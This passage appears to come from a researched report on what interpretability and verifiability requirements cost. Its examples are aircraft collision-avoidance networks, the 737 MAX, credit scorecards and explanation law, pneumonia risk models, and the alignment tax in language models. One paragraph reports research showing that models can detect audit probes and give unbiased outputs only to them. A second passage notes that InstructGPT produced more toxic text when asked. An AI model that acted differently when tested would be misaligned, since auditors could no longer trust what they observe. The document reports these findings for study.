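Regulators require large airliners to carry a system that warns of an approaching aircraft and advises the pilot how to avoid it. The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a newer family of such systems. Its designers had a computer work out the best advice for each situation in advance, rather than writing the advice as rules. They gave the computer a model of how aircraft are likely to move and set penalties for collisions and needless alerts.

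The calculation, called dynamic programming, gives each action a in each situation s an expected total cost:

C(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min C(s′, a′).

Here c is the immediate cost of the action, P is the probability that it leads to situation s′ a moment later, and the last term is the cost of the best action a′ available there. In a simplified example, a collision costs 10,000 and an instruction to turn costs 1. If flying straight has a 0.1% risk of collision and turning has a 0.01% risk, the expected costs are 10 and 2, so the system advises a turn. If the other aircraft is further away and both risks are a tenth as large, the expected costs are 1 and 1.1, so the system gives no instruction.

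ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, describes an encounter by seven variables, including the distance, both speeds and the previous advice. It chooses among five actions: do nothing, or turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees a second. The table for these turns covers 120 million situations and holds 600 million numbers. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the table takes up over 2 GB, even after the developers reduced it by a factor of 180.

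An ordinary laptop could easily hold this table. But certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, which gave the researchers a reason to use a neural network. They wanted something that would run on existing equipment, preferably in less than 120 MB.

Julian and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the table's scores, with an extra penalty for errors that would change which action scored best. The network needed only 2.4 MB and chose a different action from the table in 2% of situations. Decision trees, which are closer to readable rules, still chose a different action in over 6% of situations at sizes up to 100 MB, which is far too large for anyone to read.

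In 1.5 million simulated encounters, near collisions fell 18%, from 1.55 per 10,000 with the table to 1.27 with the network. The researchers attribute this to the network's smoother transitions between the table's grid points. But the network took 50 times as long to run, so they replaced it with 45 small ones, each for a different combination of previous advice and time until the aircraft reach the same height. They had also revised the table by then. The final networks had 1.45 near collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47 for the new table, and reversed their advice slightly more often. The table's performance tax was therefore close to zero, and its main disadvantage was its size.

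### Proofs about the compressed networks

Simulations can't show that a network never gives bad advice between the tested points. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a method for proving such things about networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, x). Each of the 45 networks had six hidden layers with 300 of these units in total. Every unit is either on or off, and if we know which ones are on, the network reduces to linear equations that standard methods can solve. But there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, far too many to try.

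Reluplex avoids splitting most units into on and off cases by letting a unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent. For example, a tiny network might compute y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and the question might be whether y can reach 0.5 when x is between 0 and 1. The method sets y to 0.5 by setting the first unit's output to 0.5. That unit's input is still 0, so the method raises it to 0.5 to match. This makes x equal to 0.5 too, and all the values are now consistent, so y can reach 0.5. The method splits a unit into its on and off cases only if the unit needs repeated repairs. To prove a property, it searches for an input that would violate the property. If the search rules out every possibility, the property holds.

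The researchers tested ten properties. The table gives six of them, with the total time for all the networks tested.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft far away and much slower: the cost of doing nothing stays below a limit | 45 | proved for 41, ran out of time on 4 | 110 for the 41 |
| Other aircraft directly ahead: never advises doing nothing (two versions) | 42 each | proved | 7.8 and 3.5 |
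| Other aircraft near, approaching from the left: advises a strong right turn | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| Large vertical separation: never advises a strong turn | 1 | ran out of time | – |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: advises the same turn or nothing | 1 | false | 11.1 |

The last result exposed a real flaw, an input for which the network disagreed with the original table, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. Another property, that doing nothing is never the worst option when the other aircraft is far away, was false for 35 networks. The researchers accepted this because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice. Here the requirement was wrong, which is a risk when people write requirements for a system that already exists.

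Reluplex's developers say they can't fully guarantee its proofs because it uses ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. The method has since spread to other kinds of network, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends it to convolutional networks, which are often used for camera images.

A more serious problem is that each property concerns one piece of advice, while avoiding a collision takes a series. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) started with two aircraft less than 500 feet apart at the same height and worked backwards, second by second, to check whether the networks' advice could have led there. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice, and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed.

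The search found collisions within about a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster one behind it, and the networks turned it back into that path. The researchers could prove safety only under narrower conditions. One proof covered the aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second, faster than an airliner cruises, and took 32 minutes to check 3.7 million cases. Another covered a single pair of slow speeds, 200 feet a second for the aircraft and 185 for the other. Both proofs applied to a modified system that rounds its measurements before passing them to the networks.

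The networks were early prototypes, and Bak and Tran did not test the table, so compression may not have caused the collisions. But the networks had satisfied most of the individual properties and still failed at the overall task.

### Traceable without being readable

The original table fits the certification process much better than the networks do. Engineers can trace each number to the model of aircraft motion and the list of penalties, repeat the calculation, and have a computer check every entry. The code that looks up the advice is short enough to test in the usual way.

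A table of 600 million numbers is hardly readable. Reading one number each second would take 19 years, and a reader could not tell from an entry such as −14.2 why the advice is to turn left. People can read the costs and assumptions used to produce the table, which is an advantage, but they still have to run the calculation to find out what advice follows. The certification rules therefore protect verifiability more than interpretability. In most aircraft software the two go together, because code is easier to trace when each line does one understandable thing.

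The case for excluding a network would weaken if engineers could verify it well enough, even if it remained opaque. *Certification of Safety-Critical Software Under DO-178C and DO-278A* (Jacklin, 2012) explains that DO-178C already has a supplement on formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs about software. Bak and Tran suggest that rounding a network's inputs could help with certification, because the network then behaves like a large table and a computer can check every case. This works only when there are few inputs, so it suits the seven variables of ACAS Xu but not a camera image.

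### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved conventional, certified code. The aircraft's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down. Its rule, simplified, was to tilt the tail surface if the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and a sensor measured too steep an angle to the air.

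The software used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The code did what its requirements specified. Four tests would achieve MC/DC on the simplified rule, and all four would pass, because MC/DC covers only the conditions in the code, and none of them compared the two sensors.

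Boeing's safety assessment had rated an unintended activation as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", partly because it assumed that pilots would react correctly within seconds. DO-178C takes such ratings from the assessment of the whole aircraft and doesn't check them. The industry already knew of this gap. *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999) reports that participants at a 1998 workshop complained that DO-178B dealt inadequately with software's effect on the safety of the overall system.

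Readability offered a chance to prevent the crashes, since anyone who looked at the design could see that it depended on one sensor. A Boeing engineer asked about this in a 2015 email, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design. The fix was also easy to understand. The revised software compares both sensors, acts only once per event and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it. Regulators still grounded the aircraft for 20 months in the United States and longer elsewhere.

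Competition also played a part, as Boeing was trying to catch up with the Airbus A320neo and wanted airlines to move their pilots to the new model without simulator training. It left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The rules had stopped Boeing from saving money on tracing and testing code, but the company could still save time and money on matters the software standard didn't cover.

### Approval of learned systems in late 2026

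Regulators are preparing a separate route for machine learning. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to each area of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In June 2026 EASA published a proposed third issue of its guidance. The planned evidence includes how developers chose and labelled the training data, how the model performs on unusual inputs, and how the operator will notice if performance declines.

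The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says that AI must be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, the roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in operation, from learning AI, which keeps adapting and so could become unsafe after approval. A fixed network is like a frozen program because the version that flies is the one the regulator approved, although no inspector can read the network. The FAA prefers to proceed one use at a time, according to Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*.

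A counterpart to DO-178C is still missing. The American body SAE International and its European partner EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write one, under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025 they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). By late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Supporting documents, including one on reinforcement learning, are due in June 2027.

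There seems to be no public example of a neural network approved for a Level A function on a civil aircraft. EASA's September 2026 paper describes uses that companies are exploring, such as assistance for pilots and air traffic controllers, but names no approved system. Learned agents have flown the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, since 2022, but it is an experimental military aircraft with safety pilots on board, so its flights provide little evidence about civil approval.

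Aircraft may first use a hybrid of learned components and conventional code. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's library, assesses *run-time assurance*, in which a monitor checks a learned component during flight and a backup can take over. If the monitor and backup are conventional code, engineers can certify them strictly and rely less on the learned component. The report still concludes that AI needs new standards and certification processes. Language models may also reduce the cost of developing and certifying conventional code. EASA says that an AI tool may not need its own approval if people or other tools independently verify all its output, which could presumably include code and tests.

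### Why the costly design survived, and at what price

In the buyer's choice rule, aviation law makes e larger than any g, because an aircraft without approval has no legal buyers. A maker that stopped tracing its code would save a great deal of money but could not sell its aircraft. Because all makers pay the same tax, each can pass much of it on to airlines and passengers without losing customers to rivals. The argument from competition assumes that no rule binds all sellers, but aviation law binds every aircraft maker.

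The traceability requirement slows adoption. Seven years after the joint committee began, developers still have no finished standard for a learned component, even a fixed one with seven inputs. Some of the technology that regulators keep out might save lives, and Hayhurst and colleagues warned in 1999 that excessive cost and delay can harm safety by holding back better equipment. With ACAS Xu, however, caution sacrificed little and probably prevented harm. The first network had 18% fewer near collisions in simulation, but most of that advantage was gone in the final comparison, and Bak and Tran then found the collisions.

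The rule works because of unusual conditions. Two companies, Boeing and Airbus, build most large airliners, so a regulator can follow each design for years. Crashes are public, and investigators usually establish the cause. Regulators can ground a whole fleet within days, as they did in March 2019, and that grounding cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. A maker can't avoid the rule by moving to another country, because its aircraft need approval wherever airlines want to register them, and Europe and the United States use the same software standard under two names.

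## Credit scores and hospital risk models

Aviation regulators examine how a company built its software. US lending law is less demanding, since it lets lenders use opaque models as long as they tell refused applicants why they were refused. Most hospital software is not subject to a similar requirement.

Lenders and hospitals estimate risk mostly from *tabular data*, tables with a row for each person and a column for each named quantity, such as age or number of late payments. On such data, a readable model usually loses little accuracy, and researchers have measured the loss fairly precisely.

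### How a scorecard works

A scorecard gives an applicant points for each fact in her file and adds them up. Lenders have used scorecards for decades, and a clerk can work one out by hand. In the invented example below, an applicant needs 280 points.

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Late payments in the last two years | none 120, one 80, more 30 |
| Share of credit limit in use | under 30% 100, 30–70% 70, over 70% 25 |
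| Length of credit history | over 10 years 90, 3–10 years 65, under 3 years 35 |
| Credit applications in the last six months | none 60, one or two 45, more 20 |

Suppose an applicant has one late payment, uses 80% of her credit limit, has five years of history and has made two recent applications. She gets 80 + 25 + 65 + 45 = 215 points, and the lender refuses her. Anyone with the table can see that she would have scored 290 and passed if she had used less than 30% of her limit.

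The points usually come from logistic regression, which gives each fact a weight so that the weights add up to the logarithm of the odds of repayment. The lender then rescales the weights into round numbers. If every 40 points doubles the odds, and the odds at the pass mark are 20 to 1, an applicant 65 points below it has odds of 20 / 2^(65/40), or about 6.5 to 1. Her estimated risk of default is 13%, compared with 5% at the pass mark.

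### The duty to give reasons

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race or sex. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender must normally notify a refused applicant within 30 days and either give the principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so telling her that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

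The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, describes a way to pick the reasons from a scorecard. The lender compares the applicant's points for each fact with the average among applicants who just passed, and reports the largest shortfalls. If those averages are 95, 78, 62 and 48, the applicant above falls short by 15 points for late payments, 53 for credit use and 3 for recent applications, so the lender would list credit use first and late payments second.

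Lenders may use other methods that give substantially similar results. They must report factors that the system actually scored, even if an applicant can't see why a factor matters (the commentary's example is the age of a car). They do not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. A lender can therefore mention her credit use in the notice without telling her that the threshold was 30%, or that crossing it would have been enough, even though the scorecard contains this information.

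### How much accuracy the readable models lose

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, compared several kinds of model on the credit files of about 300,000 people who had opened a credit card in 2012. Each file had 518 variables, and the models predicted whether the person would default within two years.

The table gives two measures of accuracy. The *area under the curve* (AUC) is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen repayer a better score than a randomly chosen defaulter, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The squared error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better.

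| Model | AUC | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.867 | 0.0934 |
| Neural network | 0.864 | 0.0950 |
| Logistic regression | 0.863 | 0.0955 |
| Random forest | 0.861 | 0.0946 |
| Commercial credit score alone | 0.843 | 0.1031 |

Boosted trees, the most accurate method, add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They ranked about 5 more pairs in every 1,000 correctly than logistic regression, and 24 more than the commercial score. Some of the 24-pair gap probably arises because the researchers trained the trees on exactly this outcome, while the commercial score serves many kinds of lender.

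The gap of 5 pairs is a very small performance tax, but a logistic regression on hundreds of variables is much harder to read than a scorecard. Credit files contain many variables that nearly duplicate each other, and the weights on such variables can be misleading. In one of Blattner and colleagues' regressions, a flag for a missing card balance has a weight of 9.50 and a flag for a missing credit limit on the same card has a weight of −9.49. The two flags almost always appear together, so their weights nearly cancel. Someone who read only one of the weights would greatly overestimate that flag's effect on the prediction.

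### The argument for targeted explanations

Blattner and colleagues use these data to argue against banning complex models. They imagine a regulator who wants something the lender doesn't, such as a smaller gap in approvals between racial groups. The regulator could allow only models simple enough to read in full, or allow any model and check a short summary of it.

In their version, the summary is a linear regression of the model's scores on five variables. The regulator sets the five weights, and the lender can choose everything else. To comply, the lender removes the part of its score that the five variables explain and substitutes the regulator's version.

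A general explanation uses the five variables that best summarise the model, such as the share of accounts that were ever overdue. A *targeted explanation* uses the five most closely related to the regulator's concern, here those that best predict whether someone belongs to a minority, including the applicant's average card limit. In the lender's preferred model, a limit one standard deviation above average lowered the predicted risk of default by about 4 percentage points, with the other four variables held fixed. With the regulator's weight, the same limit raised it by just under 1 point.

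Blattner and colleagues then approved every applicant whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85% and measured the difference in approval rates between majority and minority applicants.

| Model | Approval gap, percentage points | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, unrestricted | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, general explanation | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted explanation | 0.0 | 0.1031 |
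| Five variables, lender's choice | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Five variables, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 0.1142 |

The complex model with a targeted explanation had a smaller approval gap than either simple model and predicted default better, so both the lender and the regulator should prefer it. In a separate test with an untroubled economy, the lender's simple model approved 63% of applicants who later defaulted, compared with 53% for the unrestricted complex model. The simple model also approved slightly fewer of those who repaid. For 10,000 applicants of whom 1,500 would default, using the simple model would mean about 147 more bad loans and 123 fewer good ones.

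Their general result compares two errors. If f is the lender's ideal score and f* the regulator's, the regulator should allow complex models when

the part of f − f* that the explanation misses < the part of f* that a simple model misses,

with both parts measured as average squared error. Suppose a simple model would miss 40 units of the regulator's ideal score. If the lender's and regulator's ideals differ by 10 units and the explanation captures 7 of them, only 3 remain, and a ban would do more harm than good. A ban makes sense only when the disagreement is very large or very hard to summarise.

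The theory is convincing given its assumptions, but the experiment makes readable models look worse than they need to. A linear regression on all the variables had a squared error of 0.0959, so about 85% of the accuracy that the lender's simple model lost came from the limit of five variables, and only 15% from the readable form. The commercial score alone had an error of 0.1031, as low as the complex model with a targeted explanation. Blattner and colleagues found the same pattern with ten and twenty variables, which are closer to a real scorecard, so the result does not depend on using five. A fairer comparison would use a readable model that can also fit curved relationships, like those other researchers had built for hospitals by 2015.

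### Explanations after the fact

Lenders that use opaque models can get reasons for their decisions from software that analyses the model after it has made a prediction. The best-known tool is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It starts from an average applicant, replaces the average facts with the real applicant's one at a time, and measures how much each replacement changes the prediction. It then averages each fact's effect over the possible orders of replacement.

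Suppose a model gives an average applicant a 90% chance of repaying. Heavy credit use alone lowers this to 80%, a late payment alone lowers it to 86%, and both together lower it to 66%. Credit use therefore takes off 10 points if it is counted first and 20 if it is counted second, and SHAP assigns it the average, 15. The late payment takes off 4 or 14, so SHAP assigns it 9. Together these make up the full 24-point fall, and the lender can list credit use as the main reason for the lower score.

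This list looks much like the notice from a scorecard, but it doesn't show the applicant that the two facts make each other worse. If she paid down her balance, her predicted chance would rise by 20 points, not 15. A scorecard doesn't have this problem because each fact has the same effect whatever the others are.

A dishonest lender could also fool SHAP, which explains a model by testing it on artificial applicants, often with unrealistic combinations of traits. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built discriminatory models that detected such artificial cases and gave unbiased outputs on them. A regulator who relies on explanations therefore also has to check the model's decisions on real applications.

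In the choice rule from the start of this report, the duty to give reasons adds little to e. A scorecard produces exact reasons at almost no cost, which saves the lender a little money. But a lender that prefers boosted trees can buy the explanation tool and send a notice with the same four lines.

### The rules in late 2026

US regulators have loosened their position since 2025. In a circular about AI and complex credit models, the CFPB (2023) had told lenders that they could not tick reasons on its sample form if those reasons did not accurately describe why they refused someone. The bureau withdrew this circular and a similar one from 2022 on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). It said at the time that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" (America's Credit Unions, *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*). NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, explains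 how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court. Regulation B still requires specific reasons, and its commentary still requires them to be accurate, so the withdrawal probably weakened enforcement more than it changed the law.

A change to Regulation B also affects the argument for targeted explanations. From 21 July 2026, the regulation no longer includes the "effects test", under which a lender could break the law through a policy that harmed one group more than others, even without intending to discriminate (Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* summarises the new rule). The imagined regulator in *Unpacking the Black Box*, a study that used credit cards, wanted to reduce this kind of difference between groups. The effects test survives for home loans under the Fair Housing Act and under some state laws, but cards and other unsecured loans are among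 the areas where the change matters most (Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026). Targeted explanations require a regulator with a specific goal, and the federal regulator no longer has this goal for card lending.

Bank supervisors have also replaced the model risk guidance they had used since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The revision also cancelled a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

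Applicants in Europe have gained a stronger right to an explanation. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month (C-203/22). The phone company had turned her down because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor risk. The court held that data protection law entitles her to an explanation she can understand of the procedure and principles the agency actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that the agency could tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. If the agency claims a trade secret, a court or data protection authority reviews the information and decides how much of it she may see.

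The applicant with 215 points could be told that she would have passed with a lower balance, which is more useful than the words "credit use". But a company can produce this answer from an opaque model by lowering the balance and running the model again.

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their providers will have to manage risks, document the system, allow for human oversight and give lenders enough information to interpret the results. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments passed that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties will make opaque models more expensive to use but won't ban them.

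### The pneumonia study

In the mid-1990s a large research project, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. On one set of patients, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. On another, the network was ahead by about 0.02.

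The project also tested a method that learns if-then rules. It was less accurate than the network, but people could read its rules. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia, although doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

The rule was nevertheless true of the records. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. In an invented example, 11% of patients without asthma die. Patients with asthma would die 20% of the time with ordinary care, but intensive care lowers this to 6%. The records contain only the 6%. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would take away the intensive care that had kept these patients' death rate low.

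Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the danger. The test patients with asthma had also received intensive care, so a model that rated them low risk scored better than one that rated them high risk. Some of the measured accuracy therefore came from predicting how patients fare with their usual care, rather than how much danger they would be in without it. Caruana (2022) argues in the slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the unedited model suits a health insurer, who wants to know what patients will cost under normal care, but not a doctor deciding on treatment.

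The researchers assumed that the neural network had also learned the asthma pattern. They could have corrected it, for instance by removing the asthma column and retraining, but they worried about the faults they didn't know about. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received extra care, for example, the network might have recommended sending them home, and nobody would have found a rule that revealed it. They decided to use logistic regression on real patients instead. The regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could fix this by changing a single weight.

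The team stuck with a model it could inspect, even though this lowered AUC by between 0.02 and 0.09. Such clear cases are hard to find in factories. However, the team was not selling anything, so no rival could take its customers by offering the more accurate network.

Later work justified the team's caution. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana explains that a newer readable model, trained on the old data, also predicted a lower risk for patients with chest pain or heart disease, probably because they too got care quickly. He believes the network had learned these patterns. The project missed them in the 1990s because the rule learner happened to produce no rules about them. The logistic regression presumably had weights for both conditions, so a readable model helps people find such patterns only if someone reads all of it.

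The case also shows that targeted explanations are limited to faults someone already suspects. A regulator might suspect a gap between racial groups and target it, but nobody in the project had suspected a problem involving asthma until they read the rule.

### Models made of curves

The newer model was a *generalised additive model*. Logistic regression gives each quantity one weight, so its effect on the score has to be a straight line. An additive model replaces each weight with a curve learned from the data:

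log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here p is the probability of death, b is a starting value and each f is the curve for one quantity x, such as age. Caruana and colleagues also used an extended version, GA2M, which adds terms for chosen pairs of quantities. A reader can view each of these terms as a coloured map, for instance with age on one axis and breathing rate on the other.

They trained the models on 9,847 of the pneumonia patients and tested them on another 4,352. They also used a much larger and more recent set of records to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They compared the models with two opaque methods, random forests and a type of boosted trees called LogitBoost.

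| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairs was the most accurate on pneumonia and about as accurate as boosted trees on hospital readmission. The comparison has no neural network, but if the old network kept its lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression, it would score roughly 0.86, about the same as the best readable model. On these two tasks the performance tax is close to zero. The loss of accuracy from choosing a readable model in the 1990s was large partly because the project settled on logistic regression, which can't fit curves.

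To read the model for one patient, a doctor looks up a number on each curve and adds these numbers to a starting value. On the age curve, patients under 50 get −0.25 and those over 85 get about +0.35. Suppose the starting value is −2.1, which corresponds to the average death rate of about 11%. A patient of 86 gets +0.35 for her age, +0.40 for a high level of urea in her blood and −0.30 for asthma (the urea and asthma figures are invented). Her total is −1.65, a 16% risk of death. If the doctors change the asthma term to +0.30, the rest of the model stays the same, and her total rises to −1.05, a 26% risk.

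Doctors can't learn from the data that +0.30 is the right number, because almost no patients with asthma went without intensive care, so they have to choose the number using medical knowledge. Because the model is readable, they can find the error and change the number, but a bad guess would replace one error with another.

The curves also revealed quirks in the records. The heart-rate curve is flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the data contain no patients in that range. Hospital staff had recorded every normal heart rate as zero, so the flat stretch doesn't show that heart rate is unimportant there. In his slides, Caruana warns that sudden jumps at round numbers nearly always come from human habits or policies, not biology.

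The pneumonia model has 56 terms, and a team of doctors could check them all in an afternoon. The records for the other task have thousands of columns. A doctor can still look at the largest terms for a particular patient, but probably no one would check every term before the hospital used the model.

### Whether the trade-off is a myth

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin generalizes from results like these, calling it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She argues that simple and complicated methods often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful, well-prepared quantities.

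One of her examples is a three-part rule for predicting whether a person will be rearrested within two years. It predicts a rearrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. The rule was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use and whose formula is secret.

Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect readable models to exist. If many different models fit the data about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one is simple. She also objects to after-the-fact explanations on principle. An explanation that always matched the opaque model could completely replace it, so any simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong about what the model does.

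The measurements on tabular data mostly support Rudin. Boosted trees beat logistic regression by only 0.005 on credit files and did not beat additive models on pneumonia data. But even a small advantage can matter to a bank with millions of customers, and Rudin acknowledges that a good interpretable model can take more computing and expert effort to build. The alignment tax is then extra development work rather than lost performance, and it may shrink as search methods improve, as it did for racing programs.

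The argument is much weaker for images and other raw signals. A column called "age" has the same meaning for every patient, but the pixel in row 400, column 250 of a chest X-ray shows a rib in one patient and lung in the next, so an additive model with a million curves, one per pixel, would be useless as well as unreadable. The model has to learn which patterns matter, and neural networks are far better at this than any model people can read.

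Rudin's answer is to build partly readable networks. Her group has designed some that classify an image by comparing parts of it with parts of stored examples, so a doctor can see which earlier case a suspicious patch resembles. This helps the doctor judge the result, but a neural network still computes how similar two patches are, so the most important step remains opaque.

### Opaque imaging software in hospitals

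The US Food and Drug Administration's public list of medical devices that use AI had 1,614 entries by September 2026, according to Mesko (2026) in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Radiology accounted for 1,230 of them, or 76%. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that authorizations rose from about two devices a year before 2015 to 264 a year between 2023 and 2025. The list does not separate readable from opaque devices, but Mesko attributes the growth in radiology to deep learning, the use of large neural networks.

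These devices reached the market because the FDA mainly reviews evidence about what a device does. AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* quotes an agency statement describing a review of overall safety and effectiveness, including whether the studies covered a suitable range of people. A company can meet this standard with a network that nobody can interpret, whereas the rules for aircraft software would bar a network with any weight that the company could not trace to a requirement.

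Tests can catch some of the faults that a person would find by reading a model. In 2018 Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and found that it could tell almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from. It could then use the hospital to help predict pneumonia, which was more common in some hospitals than in others. The researchers could discover the problem without reading the network, because its accuracy often fell on images from hospitals outside its training data.

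However, most companies have not had to run demanding tests. Of the 1,614 devices, 1,553 came through the 510(k) procedure, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Mesko notes that this requires no new clinical trials. Only 21 devices went through premarket approval, the strictest procedure, which requires clinical evidence.

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registers and journals for evidence about the AI devices that the FDA had cleared by early December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered trial that followed patients forward in time. Three had been evaluated on results that matter directly to patients, such as deaths, illness or returns to hospital. For nearly all the others, the evidence concerns how well the software performs its immediate task, such as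 marking a tumour on a scan, and the pneumonia network of the 1990s also performed its immediate task very well.

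## Language models, safety training and readable reasoning

Hospitals accepted imaging networks that nobody can interpret, because regulators mostly ask how well a device works. Nobody can interpret the weights of a large language model either, and the companies that sell these models compete hard for the same customers. People who make the argument from competition usually have these companies in mind.

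For safety, developers train language models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This training carries an alignment tax but no interpretability tax, because it leaves the weights as opaque as before. Developers can also try to keep a model's written reasoning readable, and any performance they give up to do so is an interpretability tax.

### InstructGPT and a negative tax

OpenAI's GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet, not to do what a user asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) retrained it with the help of 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several answers to the same request. The researchers trained a second model to predict these rankings and used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning. They called the result InstructGPT.

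At first the retrained model did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an alignment tax, and wanted to remove it because it gives people a reason to use unaligned models. To do so, they mixed in updates on GPT-3's original kind of training text during the last stage. This reduced the losses on every test and put InstructGPT ahead of GPT-3 on one of them, but the model still did worse on translation and two reading tests.

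The contractors still rated answers from the smallest InstructGPT, which has 1.3 billion weights, above those from the 175-billion-weight GPT-3. The computing needed to run a model is roughly proportional to its number of weights, so the aligned model beat the baseline with less than 1% of the computing. By Leike's measure, the tax was about −99%. When both models had 175 billion weights, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 got a few worked examples with each request.

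The test results and the preferences differ because they cover different tasks. Classification and question answering, which public tests mostly measure, made up about 18% of what customers used OpenAI's models for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A company selling to these customers would have chosen InstructGPT even if it did not care about safety.

However, the contractors' ratings mostly measured usefulness. InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 in tasks such as summarising (21% against 41%), which benefits the user. But when a user explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. The negative tax was therefore for making the model obedient, which protects users much more than it protects people they want to hurt.

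### The loss of reasoning after safety training

Later work measured what it costs to make a model refuse. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax as a difference in scores,

tax = Φ(before) − Φ(after),

where Φ is the model's score on tests of general ability, before and after safety training. A positive result means that the model got worse.

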